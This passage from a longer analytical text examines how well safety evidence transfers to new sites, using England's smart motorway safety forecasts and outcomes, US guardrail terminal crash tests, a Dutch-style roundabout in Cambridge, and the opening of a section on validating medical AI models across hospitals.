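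Highways England said it could not rely on the full benefits of the M42 pilot until it had validated evidence from the first all-lane-running schemes. It expected improvements in the hazards affected by compulsory speed limits and their enforcement, which it identified as the main elements the two designs shared. A separate study had estimated that the new layout would increase risk by about 9% without the speed controls, so the safety argument depended on the controls outweighing the loss of the hard shoulder.

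### How the hazard log produced a forecast

Highways England used its generic hazard log to estimate the balance. *Annex C modelling of potential and outturn safety risks* describes this log as a record of all the credible, foreseeable states and events on the network that might result in harm, and says the concept dates from around 2003 for conventional motorways. Highways England adapted the log for all-lane running from one for part-time hard shoulders. It removed the hazards of opening and closing the lane, modified others and added new ones, such as a vehicle pulling out of a refuge.

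Each hazard has a score made up of three parts:

score = frequency + probability + severity.

Frequency measures how often the hazard occurs, probability how likely it is to lead to a collision, and severity how bad the collision is likely to be. The scales are logarithmic, so adding the parts multiplies the underlying quantities. One extra point means ten times the risk, and half a point means about three times. Highways England calculated the score for a vehicle that stops in a traffic lane outside peak hours as follows.

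1. Data from the M42 suggested 0.22 lane closures per mile per day, or about 80 a year, which served as a stand-in for stopped vehicles. With 80% of traffic outside peak hours, 64 of these would be off-peak. The logarithm of 64 is 1.81, and the scale adds 3, so the frequency score is 4.81.
2. About one stopped vehicle in 1,000 led to an injury accident, which corresponds to a probability score of 1. Highways England raised the off-peak score to 1.5 because more of these accidents happened outside peak hours than during them. But its own figures put 80% of the stops and only 66% of the accidents outside peak hours, which points to a lower score than for peak hours, not a higher one.
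3. These accidents were about 60% more likely than the average motorway accident to kill or seriously injure someone, so the severity score was also 1.5.
4. The total was 4.81 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 7.81. Without a hard shoulder, Highways England expected about three times as many of these stops, which raised the score by half a point to 8.31.

The scores have to be converted back before they are added to give the total risk, because a hazard scored 9 contributes ten times as much as one scored 8. Highways England forecast that total risk would fall by about 18%. The table shows where the largest changes came from. The last column is calculated from the scores and Highways England's statement that hazards scoring at least 8 made up 92% of the original risk.

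| Hazard | Score before | Score after | Effect on total risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving too fast | 9.00 | 8.77 | −9 |
| Rapid changes of speed | 8.50 | 8.16 | −4 |
| Tailgating | 8.50 | 8.20 | −4 |
| Vehicle stopped on hard shoulder or verge | 8.00 | 6.50 | −2 |
| Vehicle stops in traffic lane, off-peak | 7.81 | 8.31 | +3 |
| Vehicle leaves refuge | None | 8.00 | +2 |
| Driver fatigue | 9.00 | 9.00 | 0 |
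| Pedestrian in traffic lane | 8.50 | 8.50 | 0 |

Speeding, sudden changes of speed and tailgating account for about 17 of the 18 points of forecast improvement, and the remaining changes nearly cancel each other out. Highways England expected the speed controls tested on the M42 to reduce all three. Off-peak stops in traffic lanes made up about 1.5% of the original risk, so they would have had to become about 15 times as dangerous to cancel the forecast improvement.

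That margin depends on several judgements. For example, Highways England expected more people on foot in traffic lanes after breakdowns, but left the score for pedestrians unchanged because it assumed that signals and cameras would offset the increase. If the pedestrian risk had doubled, total risk would have been about 7 percentage points higher. Highways England described the method as only semi-quantitative and warned against giving the 18% undue weight.

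Unlike an audit, the forecast can be compared with what happened. But it was partly hindsight for the M25, because the 2015 version took early results from that motorway into account.

### Nine schemes compared with the forecast

Highways England's *Smart Motorway All Lane Running Overarching Safety Report 2019* (2019) compared nine schemes with the roads they had replaced. Each scheme had three years of data from before the conversion. The two M25 schemes had three years of data from after it, but the other seven had only about one year.

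The schemes' injury collision rate fell by 22%, from 9.89 to 7.75 per hundred million vehicle miles. The national motorway rate fell by about 11% over the same years. The schemes' rate was 11.5% lower than if it had followed that trend, a statistically significant difference.

The pooled rates probably understate the improvement. The M25 had the highest injury-collision rates of the nine schemes, and because of its longer record it accounted for 53% of the traffic after conversion but only 26% before. If each scheme had kept its own earlier rate, there would have been about 767 injury collisions after conversion. There were 538, or 30% fewer. However, the scheme with the greatest improvement, on the M1 between junctions 28 and 31, had a 60-mile-per-hour limit at peak hours to reduce air pollution. This limit was not part of the standard design and may have prevented some collisions.

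Highways England's main test was a weighted count of casualties, with a death counted as 1, a serious injury as 0.1 and a slight injury as 0.01. The agency aimed for neither the yearly count nor the rate to rise. The rate fell from 0.41 to 0.31 per hundred million vehicle miles, or about 25% using unrounded figures, close to the forecast 18% fall in total risk.

The forecasts for individual hazards were less accurate. Highways England linked collisions to hazards using police descriptions and contributory factors, and could count one collision under several hazards.

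| Hazard | Forecast change in risk | Collisions before | Collisions after | Change in collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving too fast | −42% | 109 | 30 | −46% |
| Rapid changes of speed | −54% | 116 | 37 | −38% |
| Tailgating | −49% | 477 | 193 | −21% |
| Unsafe lane changing | −33% | 280 | 167 | +16% |
| Driver fatigue | 0 | 55 | 15 | −47% |
| Vehicle drifts off the road | +6% | 114 | 13 | −78% |
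| Pedestrian in traffic lane | 0 | 6 | 6 | +95% |
| Vehicle stops in traffic lane, off-peak | +216% | 7 | 21 | +484% |

These comparisons are rough because the forecasts include severity and the collision rates do not, and the rates are not adjusted for the national trend. But some errors are too large for these differences to explain easily. Fewer vehicles than expected drifted off the road, while the risk from lane changing rose instead of falling, perhaps because a fourth lane gives drivers more chances to change lanes. The forecast total was about right partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled, so it is weak evidence that a forecast for another road would be as accurate.

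### Breakdowns in traffic lanes

Highways England had predicted that breakdowns in traffic lanes would stay below 0.35 per mile per day in each direction. To reach this figure, it assumed 12 breakdowns per million vehicle miles, or 0.78 per mile per day with 65,000 vehicles. Half of these would reach a refuge, and a tenth of the rest would stop on the verge:

0.78 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.35.

The nine schemes recorded 0.18, about half the predicted ceiling, on roads with slightly less traffic than assumed. Drivers seem to have been only slightly better at reaching refuges than Highways England expected. TransportXtra's *Smart motorways here to stay but with extra safety features* reports that 40% of breakdowns on all-lane-running motorways in 2017 and 2018 happened in traffic lanes, compared with the 45% the formula implies. So the lower figure probably came from fewer recorded breakdowns of every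 kind. Some of the difference could also come from breakdowns that nobody noticed or logged.

Injury collisions caused by these breakdowns rose from 8 before conversion to 27 afterwards, although the later period had only half as much traffic. The rates are

before: 8 / 21.76 = 0.368 per billion vehicle kilometres

after: 27 / 11.17 = 2.417 per billion vehicle kilometres.

Highways England gives 0.368 and 2.416, so the figures agree apart from rounding. The rate rose to 6.6 times its earlier level. Because the counts are small, the 95% range is wide, at about 3 to 14 times, and the forecast of about three times is at its lower end. Collisions with vehicles that had broken down on the hard shoulder or in another place of relative safety fell from 8 to 2. The combined rate for both kinds of breakdown collision was 3.5 times as high as before.

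The forecast was further off on severity. In the national records behind it, 21% of injury collisions with a vehicle parked in a traffic lane killed or seriously injured someone. On the nine schemes, 14 of the 27 such collisions did, or 52%. The hazard log's assumptions imply about 37 injury collisions from these breakdowns after conversion, about 8 of them fatal or serious, so the schemes had fewer injury collisions than implied but nearly twice as many severe ones.

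High speeds in light traffic are a plausible explanation, since 21 of the 27 collisions happened outside peak hours. The M42 pilot had kept its hard shoulder during those hours.

A red X above a lane can protect a vehicle stopped there, but only if someone has noticed the vehicle and approaching drivers obey. Highways England found that 94.3% of drivers complied on average, so about one in 18 ignored the signal. Drivers' obedience is a support factor in Cartwright's sense, and the design depends on it more when there is no hard shoulder.

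### Deaths and serious injuries

After conversion, collisions caused by breakdowns in traffic lanes made up 5% of all injury collisions but 17% of those that killed or seriously injured someone. The rate of all fatal or serious-injury collisions rose from 1.03 to 1.18 per hundred million vehicle miles. Without the breakdown collisions, it would have fallen from 1.02 to 0.98.

The national trend would have taken the rate to 1.16, and the rise was not statistically significant. Highways England concluded that there had been "effectively no change" and that all-lane running was not responsible. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because the counts (139 before and 82 after) are compatible with anything from a 12% fall to a 50% rise, so they can't rule out a harmful effect. But the pooled figures make the rise look worse than it was, because they give the M25 more weight in the later period.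 If each scheme had kept its own earlier rate, there would have been about 77 KSI collisions in that period. The actual count of 82 is 6% higher than that, compared with the 15% rise in the pooled figures.

A change in police recording makes the figures even harder to interpret. Some forces had begun to use CRASH, a system that classifies severity automatically from the type of injury instead of leaving it to an officer's judgement. Early indications were that it raised the number of recorded serious injuries by 5% to 15%. CRASH recorded 15 of the 141 serious casualties before conversion and 48 of the 89 afterwards. When Highways England corrected for this, the increase in the KSI casualty rate shrank from 0.16 to between 0.08 and 0.13 per hundred million vehicle miles. It could not correct the national trend in the same way because it did not know how much of the rest of the network's data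 came from CRASH.

How officers grade injuries does not affect the number of deaths recorded. Twenty people died before conversion and five afterwards. The death rate fell by about half, but the numbers are small enough for chance to explain the fall. Four of the five people died in collisions caused by a breakdown in a traffic lane, compared with none of the 20 before conversion.

### The 2023 assessment of 37 schemes

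National Highways later extended the analysis to 37 schemes: 15 with all-lane running, seven with part-time hard shoulders (including the M42) and 15 with variable speed limits and a permanent hard shoulder. The injury-collision rate was lower than both the earlier rate and the counterfactual at 25 schemes. The killed or seriously injured (KSI) rate was lower than before at 29, and the weighted injury rate was lower at 32.

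Six of the 15 all-lane-running schemes were worse on at least one measure. Five had higher KSI rates than before, including three of the five schemes with a full five years of data after opening. The sixth, on the M23, had a higher weighted injury rate but only one year of data.

The scheme figures can also be used to compare the pilot with its successors. The last two rows of the table show medians calculated from National Highways' rates.

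| | Injury collisions relative to counterfactual | KSI rate relative to earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| M42 pilot | −35% | −71% |
| Six other schemes with part-time hard shoulders | −12% | −53% |
| All-lane-running schemes | −29% | −13% |

Even among the schemes that kept the part-time hard shoulder, most reduced injury collisions by less than the pilot did. This may be because the M42 suited the design unusually well or because the pilot's results were partly luck. All-lane running did better than these schemes on injury collisions but much worse on deaths and serious injuries. That would be consistent with speed control preventing many ordinary collisions while breakdowns in traffic lanes cause a few severe ones.

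The KSI column is the weaker evidence because National Highways calculated no counterfactual for it and the schemes opened in different years. National KSI rates on motorways fell until about 2012 and then stalled, which would make the older schemes look better. National Highways advises significant caution when comparing schemes.

The counterfactuals for injury collisions should also be treated with caution. For the M1 between junctions 16 and 19, the rate before the scheme was 5.09, and the counterfactual rate without it was 0.92. It is hard to believe that collisions would have fallen by 82% without the scheme. National Highways counts the scheme as worse because the actual rate, 2.55, was higher than the counterfactual, although it was half the earlier rate.

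In 2021 the roads regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, pointed out that a counterfactual for a single scheme can depend heavily on the exact years chosen. When it reviewed the new assessment in March 2023, it approved of the checks and of National Highways' caution in drawing conclusions. It also noted that the death and injury measures still relied on simple before-and-after comparisons.

National Highways publishes separate post-opening project evaluations, usually one year and five years after a scheme opens. These cover traffic, the environment and safety, and give an early indication of whether a road will deliver the benefits in its 60-year business case. National Highways' *M6 junctions 10a to 13 five year post opening project evaluation* describes the later study as based on more robust data. First-year safety results can be misleading. For most of that stretch, the 2019 report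 found that the rate of KSI casualties had risen from 0.78 to 2.04, based on six casualties in the year after opening. The 2023 assessment, which compared five years before the scheme with five years after, found a rise from 1.45 to 1.50.

Even with more data, conclusions can depend on how a scheme is classified. National Highways' *M6 junctions 5 to 8 five year post opening project evaluation* calls that road an all-lane-running scheme, while the 2023 assessment counts it among those with part-time hard shoulders. Its KSI rate fell by 43%, so it would improve the record of whichever group included it.

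### The dispute and the end of the programme

The House of Commons Transport Committee objected that the pilot did not cover what the authority later built. The authority maintained that the schemes had met their overall safety objective. Its risk standard explicitly allowed it to offset an increase in one hazard with a decrease in another, as long as no group of road users was disproportionately worse off.

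The Committee has the stronger argument about whether the pilot's results would transfer. The pilot gave good reason to expect that speed control would reduce ordinary collisions, and these did fall. But it gave almost no information about breakdowns at quiet hours on a road without a hard shoulder, and most of the added harm came from those breakdowns. The authority can fairly reply that it predicted this increase, though it underestimated its size, and that the overall weighted injury rate was still lower. Someone who judges the roll-out by the overall rate could therefore defend it, but only by using the later counts, because the M42 pilot had not tested the trade-off.

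National Highways' *Smart motorways stocktake first year progress report 2021* repeated the government's conclusion that smart motorways were in most ways at least as safe as conventional ones, but "not in every way". A later review by the regulator, ORR, reported National Highways' finding that no type of motorway performed best on every measure. Smart motorways had lower rates of death or serious injury than conventional ones, but roads without a permanent hard shoulder had a higher risk of collisions with vehicles stopped in traffic lanes.

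Part-time hard shoulders, the design closest to the pilot, had a good injury record. But in its 2020 *Smart motorway safety evidence stocktake and action plan*, the Department for Transport promised to abolish them as "confusing". It also promised to speed up the installation of equipment to detect stopped vehicles on all-lane-running roads, and to add patrols where stopping places were over a mile apart.

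After the Transport Committee published its findings in November 2021, the government accepted all nine of its recommendations. According to ORR, the government also gave the regulator the task of evaluating measures against breakdowns in traffic lanes. National Highways' *Work to get under way on safety upgrade at busy motorway interchange* records that the government committed in January 2022 to pause all-lane-running schemes that had not started construction while it gathered five years of safety data.

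The government cancelled all new smart motorways on 15 April 2023, when only a third of all-lane-running schemes had five years of data. It cited a lack of public confidence and pressure on costs, not a finding that the roads were less safe than the ones they replaced. Two schemes already more than three quarters built went ahead, and existing smart motorways stayed open, with £900 million for further safety improvements.

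According to National Highways (2025), every all-lane-running motorway now has radar to detect stopped vehicles, and the annual smart-motorway safety reports have ended. The radar's value will be hard to judge from one road. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting a halving of breakdown collisions in traffic lanes requires about 47 expected collisions in the period before the radar was installed. TransportXtra reports about 19 such collisions a year on the first nine schemes combined, so even pooling all nine would require about two and a half years of records before installation and another two and a half after.

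## Controlled tests away from the site: crash barriers and a Dutch-style roundabout

The M42 pilot ran on a live motorway, whereas makers of roadside barriers qualify their products on proving grounds, where engineers choose the vehicle, speed and angle of each crash in advance. The results should transfer well, because a steel rail bends in much the same way in Texas and Tennessee and, unlike a red X above a lane, does not need drivers to obey it.

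The end of a barrier is hard to make safe. According to FHWA's *Safety Analysis of Extruding W-Beam Guardrail Terminal Crashes*, many guardrails before the 1950s ended in a bent piece of sheet metal, and the rail often speared cars that hit the end. Later designs include energy-absorbing terminals, such as the extruding terminal, in which the car pushes a steel head along the rail. The head flattens the rail and bends it aside, which slows the car.

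### How a terminal qualifies

From September 1998, FHWA allowed new hardware on the main American highways only if it met the guidelines in NCHRP Report 350, which the National Cooperative Highway Research Program had published in 1993. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute (TTI) led the team that wrote them. TTI's *Summary of NCHRP Report 350* (2014) lists up to seven crash tests for a "gating" terminal, the kind that can let a vehicle through to the ground behind the rail. In four of the tests, an 820-kilogram car and a 2,000-kilogram pickup each hit the end of the terminal at 62 miles per hour, once head-on and once at 15 degrees.

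To pass, the terminal must redirect the vehicle, stop it or let it through in a controlled way. The vehicle must stay upright, though it may roll moderately, and no debris may enter the passenger compartment. Engineers also calculate the speed at which an imaginary person without a seat belt would hit the inside of the vehicle. That speed must not exceed 12 metres per second, and the deceleration after that impact must not exceed 20 times gravity.

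The Manual for Assessing Safety Hardware (MASH), published in 2009, replaced these guidelines. FHWA has required all new crash testing to use the MASH criteria since January 2011. The MASH column below follows the summary by Iowa's transport department.

| | NCHRP Report 350 | MASH |
|---|---|---|
| Small car | 820 kg | 1,100 kg |
| Pickup | 2,000 kg | 2,270 kg |
| Mid-size car | None | 1,500 kg, unless the pickup test makes it unnecessary |
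| Angled hits on the end of a gating terminal | 15 degrees | 5 to 15 degrees |
| Tests for a terminal | Up to 7 | Up to 10 |

Both sets of guidelines aim for the "worst practical conditions", which Iowa DOT defines as the 85th percentile of impact speed and of impact angle, with vehicles at the 5th and 95th percentiles of weight. If speed and angle were independent, about 28% of crashes would exceed the 85th percentile on at least one. Not all of those would be worse than the test, since a fast car may hit at a shallow angle, but some would be much worse. A 2,270-kilogram pickup at 75 miles per hour has about 66% more energy than the NCHRP 350 pickup at 62.

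The number of tests is also small. Taken alone, even eight passes in eight independent trials would be compatible with a failure rate of 31%. Engineers can reasonably be more confident than these results justify, because they know how steel deforms and they pick impact points that are likely to cause failure. But this confidence is weaker for crashes that involve a different mechanism.

### What a real installation varies

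In 2015, a joint task force of FHWA and the state highway officials' association (AASHTO) compared test conditions with crashes on the road. It found differences in vehicle type and size, speed, the point of impact, and whether the vehicle was sliding or travelling in the direction its wheels pointed. Some sites also had ditches, kerbs, uneven ground or steep slopes near a terminal, which can make a vehicle more likely to roll over. Some crews had installed, repaired or placed terminals incorrectly. The task force could not estimate how much these faults matter, because laboratories test terminals under ideal conditions.

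Soil is another possible difference. The X-LITE, a terminal whose rail panels telescope into one another, has an anchor with a steel plate below ground, so the anchor's grip must depend partly on the soil around the plate.

Side, front-corner, and high-energy head-on impacts stood out in the crashes the task force reviewed. The tests in NCHRP 350 do not specifically address any of them. MASH adds tests at shallow angles but still has no specific test for side or corner impacts.

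The share of hits that are side impacts can differ between roads, and this affects how safe the same terminal is in use. Suppose 5% of hits like those in the tests and 40% of side impacts lead to a death or serious injury. On a straight road where 10% of hits are side impacts, 8.5% of all hits would lead to a death or serious injury. On a bend where cars often slide and 30% of hits are side impacts, the figure would be 15.5%. This calculation uses the transport formula again, but a laboratory that never tests side impacts cannot supply the 40%. Without it, a road authority could not complete the calculation even if it knew exactly how cars leave its roads.

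### The ET-Plus

The ET-Plus, an extruding terminal made by Trinity Highway Products, became the subject of the best-known American dispute about these tests. In 2005, Trinity proposed a version with four-inch channels to guide the head along the rail; an earlier version had five-inch channels. TTI's *ET Plus® Development History* (2014) records that TTI reviewed a prototype and included it in one successful test, in which a small car hit the terminal head-on. FHWA accepted the system that September, and TTI ran two more head-on tests in 2010. This is TTI's account of its own work, and TTI had also led the writing of the test guidelines.

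Critics argued that the narrower channels had made the terminal dangerous and that Trinity had not told the government about the change. A federal jury in Texas found against Trinity in 2014, but the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed the judgment in 2017, largely because FHWA had kept paying for the terminals after learning of the allegations. The case was about false claims for federal money, so neither decision settled whether the terminal was safe.

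FHWA meanwhile ordered repeat tests. Between December 2014 and January 2015, the Southwest Research Institute in San Antonio crashed vehicles into four ET-Plus terminals on rails 27¾ inches high. According to FHWA's *Full Scale Crash Testing of the ET-Plus Guardrail Terminal* (2015), the agency, the laboratory and Clay Gabler, an outside expert, evaluated the results separately. The ET-Plus passed all four tests, and later passed four more on rails 31 inches high.

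Repeat tests are weak evidence of how a product performs on the road if the maker has changed it since, so FHWA engineers also measured more than a thousand ET-Plus terminals around the country. FHWA reported that a task force concluded from these measurements that the tested terminals were representative and that Trinity had not manufactured a second version with four-inch channels. This useful check, which audited road layouts rarely get, showed that the product in the field matched the one in the laboratory. It did not establish that crashes on the road matched those in the tests, and the engineer Dean Sicking alleged that the tests had missed the worst-case conditions.

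The crash review was meant to fill this gap. FHWA gathered 1,231 cases from states, the public, safety organisations and national databases. It passed 161 to the task force, mainly severe or unusual crashes with enough detail to judge the terminal's part in them. Most involved the four-inch ET-Plus, but the task force found no evidence that the problems were limited to it.

The task force could not use the sample to rank the terminals by safety. Suppose two models each have 50 severe crashes, but publicity about the first leads people to report 40 of its crashes and only 5 of the other's. The first would look eight times as dangerous, even though both had the same number of severe crashes. The task force acknowledged this problem and did not compare the models' safety.

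Other researchers did set out to compare models. *Guardrail End Treatment Evaluation Final Report* (2017) covers Wisconsin, where the researchers chose the SKT, another terminal approved in the state, to compare with the ET-Plus. They looked for police reports from 2005 to 2013 that listed a guardrail end as the first or most harmful thing struck. Starting in 2005 limited the comparison to the years after the design change, although terminals from before the change could still have been on the roads.

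A comparison like this avoids the bias from publicity, but a model would look worse if a state installed it mainly on faster roads. The comparison terminal has also passed its tests, so even a perfect study could show only that one accepted model was safer than another. To learn how well a pass predicts safety, researchers would also need the road records of terminals that had failed, which highway agencies do not knowingly install.

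The task force advised against more NCHRP 350 tests of existing extruding terminals, because the problems it had found occurred under conditions those tests don't cover. This advice seems right, but it also means that the eight repeat tests covered only part of what the public wanted to know.

### The X-LITE

The X-LITE's approval depended partly on reasoning from one design to another. It had two versions, one installed parallel to the road and one flared away from it. The table shows how each version qualified, according to FHWA's acceptance letter (2011).

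| Test | Flared version | Parallel version |
|---|---|---|
| Small car, head-on | Run | Run |
| Pickup, head-on | Run | Run |
| Small car, angled hit on the end | Waived | Waived |
| Pickup, angled hit on the end | Waived | Waived |
| Small car, hit on the side of the rail | Run on an older model, the X-Tension | Waived |
| Pickup, hit on the side of the rail | Run | Waived |
| Pickup, from the opposite direction | Waived | Waived |

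The maker ran five of these 14 tests on the X-LITE. FHWA accepted the maker's arguments that the others would be less severe than tests already done on the same model or on the stiffer X-Tension. It also agreed that changes made after the first side test would do no harm, so the maker did not need to repeat that test. None of this is unreasonable, since full-scale crash tests are expensive and engineers can often tell which of two impacts is worse. But the waived tests included every angled hit on the end of the terminal, and some later problems with extruding terminals involved hits near the corner of a vehicle.

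The safety of a terminal that passed also depended partly on its site. In one test of the parallel version, the small car rolled by slightly more than 50 degrees and travelled over 20 metres behind the rail, yet the test met all the criteria. FHWA remarked that gating terminals need a relatively clear and level area behind them. That area is a support factor in Cartwright's sense, and a terminal has the same certificate whether or not its site provides one.

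By 2017, FHWA had received a request to re-examine the X-LITE's eligibility. In *Information on Guardrail Terminals*, Alicandri (2017) reported for the agency that an expert new to the case had found no notable concerns with the original tests. About 14,000 X-LITE terminals were on state roads in 29 states. Georgia, Missouri, Oregon, Tennessee, Virginia and Arizona had removed the X-LITE from their approved product lists. Those that gave a reason said they were moving to terminals that met MASH, so the removals are weak evidence that the X-LITE had performed badly. Three states did report concerns, including construction difficulties and general quality.

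Alicandri also cited early results from more than 200 crashes in a pilot study of nine terminals. The share of crashes with a death or serious injury gave no sign that any of the nine was unsafe, but there were too few crashes to reliably detect an unsafe one. If each terminal had about 22 crashes, one with no severe crashes could still have a true severe share of 13%. Reliably distinguishing a terminal with a 5% share from one with a 10% share would take about 430 crashes with each.

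The pilot's final report did not support using the pilot this way. The study was meant to find out whether highway agencies could collect such data as part of their normal work, and it "did not evaluate nor did it compare the performance of specific devices" (FHWA, 2021).

### What an in-service evaluation needs

FHWA's 2017 memorandum only encouraged states to do in-service evaluation, the barrier engineers' form of in-service monitoring. NCHRP 350 had already included a chapter on it in 1993, and the National Cooperative Highway Research Program published detailed instructions in 2002. In its acceptance letter for the X-LITE, FHWA reserved the right to withdraw approval if the terminal proved unsafe in service, but that right is hard to use without a way to learn how the terminal performs on the road.

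Exposure is the hardest part to measure. An agency needs an inventory of where each model of guardrail terminal, or end, is installed, and a record of minor hits as well as severe ones. If it investigates only deaths and serious injuries, it misses the crashes in which the terminal worked. In one set of national data, 61% of crashes in which a guardrail end was the most harmful object caused only property damage. If a driver hits a terminal and drives away, there may be no police report, though a repair crew will eventually find the damage.

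Investigators also have to record the angle and point of impact, the condition of the installation and the ground around it, preferably with photographs taken before the repair. The pilot in California, Massachusetts, Missouri and Pennsylvania showed that ordinary crash-response staff could do this. FHWA then advised collecting the same data for crashes of every severity and estimating in advance how many cases are needed.

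Even so, the pilot covered only passenger vehicles that hit the terminal's head with their front. It excluded side impacts, which the 2015 task force had identified as one of the main problems. Serious cases are also rare in any one state. In 2013, guardrail ends of every kind were the most harmful object in roughly 66 American road deaths, about 0.2% of the total. A state would therefore have to pool its data with other states that recorded the same things.

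### The roundabout on a test track

Barrier tests at least include crashes. Tests of a junction layout involve members of the public, so researchers cannot stage crashes and have to measure something else.

On a Dutch-style roundabout, cyclists ride on a separate ring around the outside, and drivers give way to them when entering and leaving. Before Britain had one on a public road, the Transport Research Laboratory (TRL) built a full-scale version on its test track for London's transport authority. TRL's *TfL cycle and Dutch roundabout trials* (2016) describes a programme that tested six kinds of new cycling infrastructure with 6,250 members of the public over more than 130 days of trials. The researchers watched how people behaved, ran focus groups and gave out questionnaires. They tried several entry designs and studied the roundabout's safety and capacity.

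These methods can show whether people understand a layout and how they behave when they first meet it, but they can't measure its crash rate, however large the trial. Suppose a roundabout is used by 10,000 people a day and has two collisions a year, or about one for every 1.8 million trips. At that rate, if all 6,250 participants had gone round the test roundabout 100 times each, the researchers should have expected about a third of a collision. TRL also had to keep the participants safe, and people who know that researchers are watching may drive more carefully than usual.

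Trials on real roads can also draw on accident records. *Cyclists at `continental' style roundabouts*, by Lawton, Webb and colleagues, used these records with video and interviews to study cyclists' safety before and after narrower roundabouts were installed at four trial sites in Nottingham, Woking and Gloucester.

### Collisions in Cambridge

Britain's first Dutch-style roundabout on a public road opened in July 2020 at Fendon Road in Cambridge, where many people cycle. The BBC's *Cambridge* reported six collisions at the old roundabout from 2017 to 2019, all minor, and ten at the new one in its first three years or slightly less. Three of the ten were serious. Eight of the ten involved cyclists, one a pedestrian and one a driver.

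If use had been the same in both periods and the layout had made no difference, each of the 16 collisions would have been equally likely to fall in either period, and the chance of ten or more falling in the second would have been 0.23. But use was not the same. The county council said that the number of cyclists rose by almost 50% between 2017 and 2022, and the number of pedestrians by about 30%.

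The rise cannot be assumed to apply to the whole period. The roundabout opened during the pandemic, when lockdowns reduced traffic in its first year, and cycling in 2018 and 2019 may already have been higher than in 2017. The table shows how the result depends on average use after opening, assuming that collisions rise in proportion to use.

| Use after opening, compared with 2017–2019 | Chance of ten or more of the 16 collisions after opening |
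|---|---|
| 20% lower | 0.12 |
| The same | 0.23 |
| 20% higher | 0.35 |
| 50% higher | 0.53 |

None of these figures is strong evidence that the layout is either more dangerous or safe. If use stayed the same, the 95% range for the change in collisions runs from a 45% fall to a rise of more than 450%. Even if use rose by the full 50%, the risk per trip could have fallen by 63% or nearly quadrupled.

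The result also depends on which years are compared. When councillors approved the scheme, *Cambs unveils cycle-friendly roundabout design* (Huseyin, 2016) reported 15 accidents in the previous five years, or three a year. The rate then fell to two a year before the new layout opened, as regression to the mean would predict for a site chosen for its bad record. At three a year, the old roundabout would have had nine collisions in three years, almost the same as the ten at the new one. The start year could therefore be chosen to favour the design (2012) or to count against it (2017).

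The three serious collisions are more worrying because all of them were among the later ten. But if three of the 16 collisions were serious at random, that would happen about one time in five. By the earlier sample-size formula, a site with two collisions a year would need decades of records to show whether the pattern was due to chance.

The council pointed out that it had carried out regular road safety audits, three of them since the roundabout was built. But an audit does not include an expected number of collisions to compare with the ten that occurred.

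### Whether drivers give way

The layout works only if drivers give way, and researchers can measure how often they do much sooner than they can measure collisions. Transport Initiatives' *Fendon Road Dutch Style Roundabout Study*, carried out for the county council, used fixed and mobile cameras and found that drivers gave way to 88.1% of cyclists and 94.1% of pedestrians. Drivers gave way more often in 2021 than in 2020, and more often than at similar crossings away from roundabouts. They also did so more often in mild congestion than in free-flowing traffic, probably because they were driving more slowly and not looking so far ahead.

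About one cyclist in eight still met a driver who did not yield. A cyclist who crosses two arms, with a car approaching at each, would meet at least one such driver about 22% of the time if the two drivers' behaviour were independent. Most of these encounters end with the cyclist braking rather than in a collision.

Transport Initiatives could not say how well the design would work in places with fewer cyclists, because the only roundabout of this type was in Cambridge, a city with a high proportion of them. Drivers there expect bicycles, so the 88% figure could be too optimistic for a town where a driver meets one at the roundabout every few days. The track trials do not show whether it is, since participants in a cycling trial presumably expected cyclists too.

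British rules had already changed the Dutch design before it was built in Cambridge. Steve Essex explained in Transport Initiatives' *Dutch Style Roundabouts Briefing Note* (March 2024) that three of the four arms have "parallel" crossings, where cyclists legally have to make sure that drivers are giving way before they cross. The fourth arm has a cycle priority crossing, with give-way markings on the road, and cyclists there can ride straight over. A significantly higher proportion of drivers yielded there. The council wanted give-way markings on the other three arms too, but the Department for Transport refused.

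This comparison is more informative than the collision count because all four arms are in the same city, with the same weather and mostly the same drivers. However, it compares only one arm with three, and the fourth arm's pedestrian crossing is also set apart from its cycle crossing. Even so, the comparison suggests that a detail another council might overlook affects whether the design works.

The national guidance recommends a third layout, with straight parallel crossings instead of the curved ones in Cambridge. Essex argued that this layout poses significant risks to users and that the government should therefore significantly amend or withdraw the guidance. Several councils had shown interest in building their own roundabouts, and those that follow the guidance would build a different layout from the one researchers filmed.

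Councils could film their own roundabouts. Detecting a fall in yielding from 88% to 80% takes about 325 encounters at each of two roundabouts, which cameras could record in days or weeks where enough people cycle. A council that found such a fall could add markings or slow the traffic before many people were hurt. It would still not know how many collisions to expect at a given rate of yielding, because ten collisions at one roundabout are too few to estimate that.

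## Medical AI tested in one hospital and used in another

Researchers can count a medical model's errors at a new site much sooner than a council can count collisions at a new roundabout. A busy hospital sees more cases of a common disease in a month than most junctions see collisions in a decade, and its doctors often know within days whether a diagnosis was right. External validation tests a finished model on data from a place that played no part in building it. Local validation tests the model at the site that will use it, on that site's own cases.

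### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher scores to patients with a condition than to patients without it. Researchers usually measure it by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

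Calibration means that predicted risks match what happens. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of a condition, about 20 of them should have it. (For crash models, the word referred to the adjustment that produces this match.) A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Halving every risk from a well-calibrated model would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but each patient's predicted risk would be half what it should be.

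Staff who respond to alarms care most about how many of them are true. This depends on sensitivity (the share of patients with the condition that the model flags), specificity (the share of patients without it that the model leaves alone) and prevalence (the share of all patients who have it):

share of alarms that are true = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

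Suppose that a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% at two hospitals, each with 1,000 patients.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 (10%) | 20 (2%) |
| True alarms | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 47% | 14% |

With the same model, staff at the second hospital get about six false alarms for every true one and may start to ignore them.

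If only prevalence differs, the second hospital can correct the predicted risks. The odds of having the condition are 0.111 at the first hospital and 0.020 at the second, so the second hospital multiplies each patient's predicted odds by 0.020 / 0.111 ≈ 0.18. A predicted risk of 47% corresponds to odds of 0.89. The correction reduces these to 0.16, a risk of 14%.

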